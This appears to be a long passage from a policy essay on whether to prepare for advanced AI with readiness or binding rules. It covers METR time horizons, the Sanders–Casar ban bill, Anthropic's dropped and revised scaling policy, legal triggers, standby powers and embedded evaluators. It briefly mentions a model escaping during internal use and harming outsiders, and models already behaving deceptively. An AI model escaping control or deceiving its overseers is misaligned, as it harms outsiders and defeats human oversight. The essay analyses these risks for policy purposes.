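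ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested whether errors in the human times could distort METR's results. A plausible systematic error could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The argument about slow institutions depends almost entirely on the doubling time. If METR's current horizon were 2.3 times too high, models would reach any given level only about four months later than METR's figures suggest. A 10% error in the doubling time would change the three-year figure from about 1,000 times to somewhere between 550 and 2,200.

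*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) raises a more serious doubt, about whether the tests resemble real work. It compares estimates based on METR's chart with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the estimated task lengths were 33 times those that OpenAI's models managed for its own staff, and 41 times those at Google. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if it stayed the same size, real work would lag the chart by about 18 months. Naam argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal figure rose more slowly between June and October than the chart implied. The evidence covers only a few months at two companies, and Anthropic, which might be ahead, hasn't published comparable data.

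The trend could also speed up. Mowshowitz thinks a naive extrapolation of METR's findings at Anthropic puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He acknowledges that the estimates could be wrong or a bottleneck could appear.

But the critics' argument doesn't depend on the thousandfold figure. If the horizon doubled only once a year, it would still grow eightfold in three years, from 27 hours to more than five working weeks. Institutions that take three years to build would face a noticeably different technology under almost any forecast except a stall. How much that matters depends on how quickly people put the new abilities to use, which METR doesn't measure. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that to take decades, though they accept that attackers may move faster than businesses.

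### Are binding rules any quicker?

Supporters of readiness reply that rules are slow too. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the European Parliament passed it in March 2024. The Commission gained the power to enforce the parts on general-purpose models in August 2026, more than five years after it proposed the law.

Rules written early can also be wrong. The original proposal for the EU AI Act sorted AI systems by their purpose, such as screening job applicants or scoring loans, and had no specific rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, while the bill was still before the Parliament, and lawmakers had to add duties for these models. If the law had passed in its first form, the AI Office would have had few rules to apply to OpenAI in 2026.

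People worried about AI can draw the opposite lesson from this history, that a long delay between proposing a rule and enforcing it is a reason to propose the rule sooner. Europe could demand answers from companies within weeks of its powers taking effect because it had proposed the law in 2021. It could also cover chatbots within about 16 months of ChatGPT's release because a bill was already moving through the Parliament.

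Some rules take much longer to put in place than others, though both sides tend to treat them alike. SB 53 took effect about seven months after its first Senate vote. The Commerce Department's letter forced Anthropic to withdraw two models within a day or so, under a law Congress had passed eight years earlier. Governments act quickly when the legal authority already exists, but they act clumsily when, as in June, nobody has prepared to use it well. These cases support building authority and expertise together. Winter and Bullock recommend both legal authorities and staff, but not the emergency powers officials would need to stop a dangerous model quickly.

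### The proposal to pause first

One response to slow institutions is to hold AI back until those institutions are ready. On 23 September 2026, the independent senator Bernie Sanders and the Democratic congressman Greg Casar presented a bill to do that, two weeks after an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned over the risk of human extinction. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #81* that his post drew a surge of public attention and that chief executives of AI companies then called for a slowdown. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also places the bill among calls from industry and government for a pause.

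Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of the bill, set out its main parts:

- a permanent ban on developing or using artificial superintelligence;
- a pause on advanced AI development until a new federal regulator is running and has set clear rules and a process for reviewing models;
- up to 20 years in prison for people who break or evade these provisions, and the "corporate death penalty" for companies;
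- a US policy of seeking international agreements to prevent superintelligence anywhere.

Advanced systems would need federal approval before release once the pause ended, according to Fortune's *'It doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). Under the bill, a slow agency would delay AI companies instead of leaving the public unprotected, so the companies would want Congress to staff it quickly. Unlike a hiring plan, the approval requirement would protect the public even if the agency could not keep up with the doublings.

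The bill defines superintelligence vaguely, which is the weakness that supporters of readiness expect in early rules. The sponsors' summary defines it partly as a system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Many people would say that current models already match people on a broad range of tasks. A prosecutor and a company could disagree about whether a model meets the definition, with prison sentences depending on the answer.

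The bill would also need a good deal of state capacity. The new agency would monitor frontier systems at every stage and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. Barnett's paper suggests that officials couldn't verify the destruction, since nobody can prove that every copy of a model is gone. Barnett also thinks other countries' progress would undermine a pause in the United States alone, which could happen here unless the international agreements came quickly. People who want this bill therefore have strong reasons to want the experts and chip records that readiness could supply.

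Employees of leading AI companies, including a researcher in OpenAI's safety group, endorsed the bill. An Associated Press report in Fortune described it as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress that had struggled to agree even on milder measures. President Trump was resisting calls for more oversight at the time. Democrats will control both chambers from January, but a ban might still lack a majority, and the president could veto it.

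### Does readiness give politicians cover?

The remaining claim is that readiness lets a government say it is dealing with AI, and that pressure for rules then fades. A direct test would compare similar governments that did and didn't adopt readiness measures. Too few governments are at the frontier of AI for that comparison, so the evidence consists of individual cases.

Some cases support the critics' claim that readiness delays action. Britain has run a well-funded testing institute since 2023, but a year after promising to make its testing agreements legally binding, the government had not introduced a bill. In the United States, Trump signed the voluntary accord with six AI companies six days after Sanders and Casar presented their ban, and told reporters that the companies should police themselves. Both governments may have had other reasons for avoiding rules, such as fear of losing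 investment or falling behind China. The accord also consists mostly of company promises, which is less than Winter and Bullock ask for.

Other cases suggest that readiness doesn't satisfy people for long. The *AI 2027* writers signed a joint essay on transparency and expertise in November 2025, and by the following August they were proposing data centre inspections. Amodei backed disclosure laws and then asked for a government power to block unsafe models. In September 2026, almost a year after signing the disclosure law SB 53, Newsom ordered officials to speed up a California law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies. He would have had little reason to do that if disclosure had relieved the pressure on him to act.

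Newsom's record is the closest thing to a test. In 2024 he vetoed a bill with binding rules and asked experts for a report, as a politician looking for cover might do. A year later he signed a law based on that report. California lost a year, in which METR's horizon would have grown about eightfold at its earlier doubling time of four months. It also lost the release ban and the shutdown requirement, at least for now. In exchange it got a law that passed by wide margins and has lasted. Whether that was a good trade depends on whether the release ban would have prevented a catastrophe or proved unworkable. The episode doesn't settle that question, but it does show that asking for a report led to a law.

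The most prominent accusation of false reassurance in 2026 was against Anthropic. On 18 November, the day before the company's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*, a public statement accusing Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public". *AISN #86* reported more than 1,000 signatories within a week (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

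Constantin (2026) points out in *'Not a safe AI company'* that the signatories disagree about nearly everything else in AI policy. They include the president of Barnett's institute, the leaders of groups that campaign for a pause, and all three writers of the paper on evidence-based policy. They also include Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, and Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, which promotes openly available models.

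The wording helped make that possible. The statement says that Anthropic "lobbied for self-serving regulation", a complaint that an opponent of regulation could make. Constantin reports that the Center for AI Safety's announcement also accused the company of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills, a complaint that a supporter of regulation could make. So the signatories agreed that a company's reputation for caution can mislead people, but left open what the law should do about it.

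This is some evidence that people with opposed views fear the mechanism the critics describe, in which a show of caution replaces actual caution. It has no bearing on whether government testing bodies have the same effect. A testing institute gains much less from reassuring people than a company does, since a company attracts customers and investors by seeming safe. The British institute has published alarming results about the models it tests. The politicians who oversee it may still prefer commissioning another report to passing a law.

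Older cases show that a research programme can either delay rules or lead to them. In 1980 Congress set up a ten-year federal study of acid rain. The Reagan administration cited the need for more research when it opposed new limits on power stations, and Congress didn't require deep cuts in sulphur dioxide until 1990. In 1985 governments signed a convention on the ozone layer in Vienna that committed them to little more than doing research and sharing information. But two years later, in Montreal, they agreed to binding cuts in the chemicals that destroy ozone.

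The discovery of the ozone hole, which scientists announced in 1985, did much to speed up the negotiations. Manufacturers also expected to be able to sell substitutes, while the cost of cutting sulphur fell on power companies and coal-mining regions that fought the cuts. But the delegates in Vienna, unlike Congress in 1980, had also called for a conference on binding limits along with the research, to be held in 1987 if possible.

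## Can preparation be designed to meet both objections?

The delegates in Vienna planned their next step while the research was still under way. Several AI proposals similarly settle in advance what will happen if AI becomes dangerous. Others try to reassure regulation skeptics by giving new powers an end date or narrowing their use. To meet both objections, a design has to limit how far officials' powers can spread and make action more likely when it is needed. These aims conflict because the easiest way to stop a power from spreading is to make it hard to use.

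### Promises with a tripwire

An if-then commitment is a promise to take a specified action if AI reaches a stated capability. Karnofsky (2024), who helped develop the idea, gives an example in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*. The tripwire, or "if," is a model that can advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The developer may then offer the model only in ways that would reliably stop a determined person from getting such advice, and it must store the weights securely enough that terrorists would be very unlikely to get them. A developer that can't do both should not release the model or even keep it.

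It is hard to tell whether a model has crossed the tripwire. The ideal experiment would ask people without expertise to make a weapon, some with the model's help and some without, and compare how often each group succeeded. Nobody can safely run it, so researchers use substitutes, such as harmless laboratory tasks that resemble the hardest steps, or a biology quiz. A model that fails an easy quiz probably can't help someone make a weapon, but a model that passes may not be able to either. Karnofsky therefore suggested acting when tests showed that a model was getting close to the tripwire.

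He thought the promise could be an appealing compromise. People who expect dangerous AI soon would expect the promise to bring strong safeguards soon, while people who doubt the danger would expect to pay for little more than the tests. Models that stayed below the tripwire would face no new restrictions.

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund), an analysis from the research organisation GovAI. The promises had some effect. In May 2025 Anthropic put stricter safeguards on models that might help someone make chemical or biological weapons, and OpenAI followed its own framework when it slowed Astra's development in August 2026.

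In February 2026, however, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if it couldn't make its models safe enough. Anthropic (2026) explained that the thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies took so long that stronger models were available before they finished. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but this was harder when it wasn't clear that a threshold had been crossed. Mengesha cites experiments modelled on climate negotiations in which people stopped paying to prevent a shared disaster once they didn't know where the danger point was.

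The other reason was competition. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The old policy had also given the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could mean a costly pause. A footnote already let Anthropic relax its safeguards if rivals passed a threshold without similar protections. The new policy keeps the existing safeguards, adds public risk reports every three to six months, and turns most of the stronger measures into recommendations for the whole industry.

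Many outsiders concluded that Anthropic had broken its word, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, replied in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company could always revise the policy, though he accepted that people could easily think it was binding. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to prefer it to a promise that the company would not keep. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a LessWrong essay, argues more broadly that AI has already met, or nearly met, the conditions for a pause that people might have written in 2020, such as models behaving deceptively, yet nobody paused. A skeptic could answer that those conditions would have stopped fairly harmless systems, which is a reason to distrust tripwires written years ahead.

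Nine months after dropping the commitment, Anthropic paused anyway. Parekh (2026), summarising an essay by Amodei in his newsletter, reports that the company stopped general releases of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse, and postponed the first main stage of training its next model from November to at least January. Amodei called these steps experiments, not permanent commitments. A company can evidently slow down without a formal trigger, but no outsider could have required this pause or can stop it from ending early. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the company that is winning the race set the pace.

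### Triggers and standby powers in law

A law can take the decision away from the company. The EU's AI Act automatically presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it, a tenth of California's threshold. The extra duties for advanced models then apply. The developer has two weeks to notify the Commission and may dispute the presumption. Officials don't have to judge how dangerous the model is, so this trigger avoids the ambiguity that weakened Anthropic's.

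Computing power is a poor guide to danger, though. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, points out that many compute thresholds would have missed the first reasoning models, which were among the most capable of their time. As training gets cheaper, a fixed threshold also starts to cover smaller companies that may struggle to comply. A trigger based on capability would track danger better, but someone would have to decide when a model had reached it.

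In November 2026 Amodei proposed leaving that decision to the government. He wants federal law to block the training or release of models whose abilities exceed what their safeguards can handle. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that he suggested letting CAISSI, the federal testing centre, decide when a pause is warranted. The centre would face the same ambiguous tests as Anthropic did, with much less money.

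A legal duty to test doesn't solve this problem. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised a proposed framework under which the centre would have to evaluate every frontier model before release but couldn't block a release, and developers could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline. The requirement would therefore depend on the centre having enough staff to test models on time. That is a good argument for readiness, since a trigger does almost nothing without staff to act on it.

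Lawmakers can also undo a trigger they come to dislike. In 2011 Congress passed a law that would cut federal spending automatically if a committee failed to agree on savings. The committee failed and the cuts began in 2013, but Congress repeatedly loosened the limits until they expired in 2021. Congress would face similar pressure to loosen an AI trigger that held back American models while Chinese companies kept releasing theirs.

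Standby powers leave the decision to officials but set its limits in advance. A bipartisan bill from July 2026 would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were considering a broader power to block unsafe models in September, along with an override of state AI laws. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill* reports that Anthropic's own proposal for a federal law would apply only where at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage were at stake. It would also effectively make the Commerce Department, which sent Anthropic the June letter, the only agency able to stop a model.

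Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 has tighter limits. Ministers can make emergency regulations if the need is urgent and existing law may be insufficient. The regulations lapse unless Parliament approves them within seven days, and they expire after at most 30 days, though ministers can make them again. The act passes the first test well but the second less clearly. During COVID, ministers chose not to use it and asked Parliament for a separate law.

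Regulation skeptics might reasonably prefer a written standby power to the improvisation of June 2026, but only if Congress also narrowed the older powers. Otherwise officials could use whichever had fewer limits. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that the government could already make companies slow down with little setup, though preparation would make the slowdown cheaper and more effective. If that is right, a new statute would mainly add procedures and limits, so skeptics would have more reason to want it and people worried about AI would have less.

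### End dates and walls

A sunset clause makes a law expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it. These clauses have a mixed record of limiting laws. Britain's main COVID law had a two-year limit and needed a vote every six months, and most of its temporary powers ended on schedule in March 2022. The Patriot Act, which expanded US surveillance after the attacks of September 2001, had expiry dates on 16 provisions, but Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006. A regulation skeptic therefore can't count on an end date, particularly once an agency and its contractors depend on the law.

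Useful laws with expiry dates sometimes lapse by accident. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 encouraged companies to tell the government about cyberattacks and generally barred agencies from using that information to punish or regulate those companies. It was set to expire after ten years, and in the autumn of 2025 it lapsed for about six weeks during a government shutdown, although members of both parties wanted to keep it. An AI reporting law with a time limit could also lapse because of an unrelated budget dispute.

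Limits on how reports can be used often do more for readiness than end dates, because people report more when reporting can't hurt them. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report mistakes and near misses to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the reports. The Federal Aviation Administration, which can suspend a pilot's licence, doesn't use these reports in enforcement, except for accidents and crimes. AI companies could have a similar arrangement, but removing names would achieve little because there are only about five frontier developers, and officials could usually guess which one had reported.

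Exceptions to the wall are a harder problem. If testers found that a model could help someone start a pandemic, a strict wall would keep them from telling the officials who could stop its release. But if the wall has an exception for imminent danger, a regulation skeptic will expect officials to interpret "imminent" too broadly. For the classified cyber tests under the June 2026 order, the Federation of American Scientists suggests a partial separation, in which federally funded research centres would check the National Security Agency's work and federal agencies would still make the final decision. These centres do little outside work and take no money from developers, so they have less reason than the agency or the companies to want a particular answer. This check would take time, which matters more if AI is advancing quickly.

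Winter and Bullock would rely mainly on oversight by elected officials. In 2026 that oversight was no protection against the White House, which set up the secret tests itself. Winter and Bullock also suggest that governments be allowed to use only AI systems shown in standard tests to refuse illegal orders. This would make it harder to use AI against citizens, but it would not stop an agency from regulating too much within the law.

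### Private overseers

Ball's 2025 proposal would give most of the supervision to private organisations. A government commission would license several of them to set safety standards, and AI developers could choose whether to join one. Each organisation would audit its members every year. In return, people harmed by a customer's misuse of a certified developer's model couldn't sue the developer for damages. The protection would not cover reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent conduct, and the organisation could withdraw it from developers that broke the standards.

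Ball thinks ordinary liability rules suit AI badly. He imagines a world of apes in which someone finds a spring whose water gives the drinker human intelligence, and asks whether the spring's owner should be liable for everything anyone does with it afterwards. He would still hold companies liable for harm from their own use of a model, such as when a model escapes during internal use and harms outsiders. A similar incident happened in July 2026.

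The proposal limits the spread of government power well. The commission could license, investigate and dismiss overseers, but it would have no broad authority to write rules, and developers could stay out. To stop companies from all choosing the most lenient overseer, the commission could revoke that overseer's licence, and every member would lose its protection. Ball calls this a "blunt instrument". The commission might hesitate to use it because there are so few frontier companies and it would also punish members that had done nothing wrong.

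It does less to make action more likely in an emergency. Nobody in the system could order a company to hold back a model. The main penalty is the risk of being sued after the harm, and a company facing damages larger than its total assets has little extra reason to avoid an even bigger disaster.

Ball's design depends on readiness because a public office would still have to supervise the overseers. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that with roughly five frontier developers, government testers could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from scratch. Companies might also pick the most lenient auditor, a practice called "evaluator shopping". Anthropic's framework for legislation would address this by rating evaluators and assigning them to companies, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Assignment would solve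 that problem, but it would also end much of the competition Ball wants.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to its own staff's, comparing them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. CyberScoop reports that SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture also have evaluators inside the company, though according to Anthropic's October announcement, evaluators other than METR get less access and narrower rights to publish. In November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, including METR. It can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

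These arrangements address a weakness that Williams and Freund saw in Anthropic's February policy, which left the company "grading its own homework". An evaluator who works inside the company can see problems that won't show up in the finished model, such as safety tests that staff cut short. But the company still controls part of what the public learns, as METR's heavily redacted October assessment showed.

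The comparison with bank examiners overstates METR's power, because examiners work for a regulator that can order a bank to change its practices. METR can only publish its findings, and nobody has to respond to them. Regulation skeptics can easily accept evaluators on these terms because the government gains no power. People worried about AI get an early warning, but nobody has a duty to act on it, and the companies could end the arrangements. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants a law requiring embedded evaluators, testing, audits and waiting periods. Such a law would make the arrangement more reliable but, on the narrow definition, would also turn it into regulation.

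### One design worked through

Suppose Congress tried to reassure both sides with a single law. Developers above California's revenue and computing thresholds would report their test results and serious incidents to the federal testing centre every three months. No agency could use the reports to fine or license a company unless outside assessors found that a model gave novices substantial help in making a weapon that could kill thousands. After such a finding, the developer would have to withhold the model for 90 days, and only a court could extend the delay. The law would expire after five years unless Congress renewed it.

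How much the expiry date matters depends on a person's forecast. The figures here are invented and based on a constant yearly chance of a model first reaching the danger point.

| Chance each year | Reached within five years | Reached later or never |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 95% |
| 10% | 41% | 59% |
| 40% | 92% | 8% |

Someone who puts the chance of the danger arriving at 40% a year loses little from the five-year limit, because the danger would almost certainly arrive while the law was in force. A forecast skeptic who puts it at 1% a year expects the law to expire unused, which is roughly what they want. The limit is worst for people in the middle. At 10% a year, there is a 24% chance that the danger arrives in the second five years, when the law would be in force only if Congress had renewed it.

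The trigger has the opposite effect. Suppose frontier companies together release 20 models a year and the assessors wrongly flag 2% of the safe ones. Over five years, that would mean about two needless delays and an 87% chance of at least one. Parekh reports Amodei's view that even six weeks is a long time when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A mistaken 90-day delay could therefore take away a company's lead. If the assessors demanded stronger evidence before flagging a model, they would miss more of the dangerous ones.

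| Part of the law | What a regulation skeptic would still object to | What someone worried about AI would still object to |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly reports | Officials would have a permanent list of whom to regulate if Congress kept renewing the law | Companies report only the tests they choose to run |
| Limits on use | Later amendments could widen the exception | Warnings might reach the right officials too late |
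| Trigger and delay | Mistakes are costly, and Congress could turn the delay into a licence | The trigger covers one known danger, and the delay doesn't stop training or internal use |
| Five-year expiry | Agencies and auditors would lobby for renewal | The law could lapse by accident |

Separate time limits would remove part of this conflict. Congress could let reporting, hiring and testing continue, with regular reviews, and put short time limits on anything that restricts a company, as Britain's emergency law does. The preparatory work would then survive a budget dispute, while a ban on releasing a model would need fresh approval every month or so. A regulation skeptic who objects even to reporting would still vote against the plan. Someone who fears that a model could escape before its release would want the trigger to apply during training, so assessors would have to enter the laboratory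 before anyone knows what the model can do.
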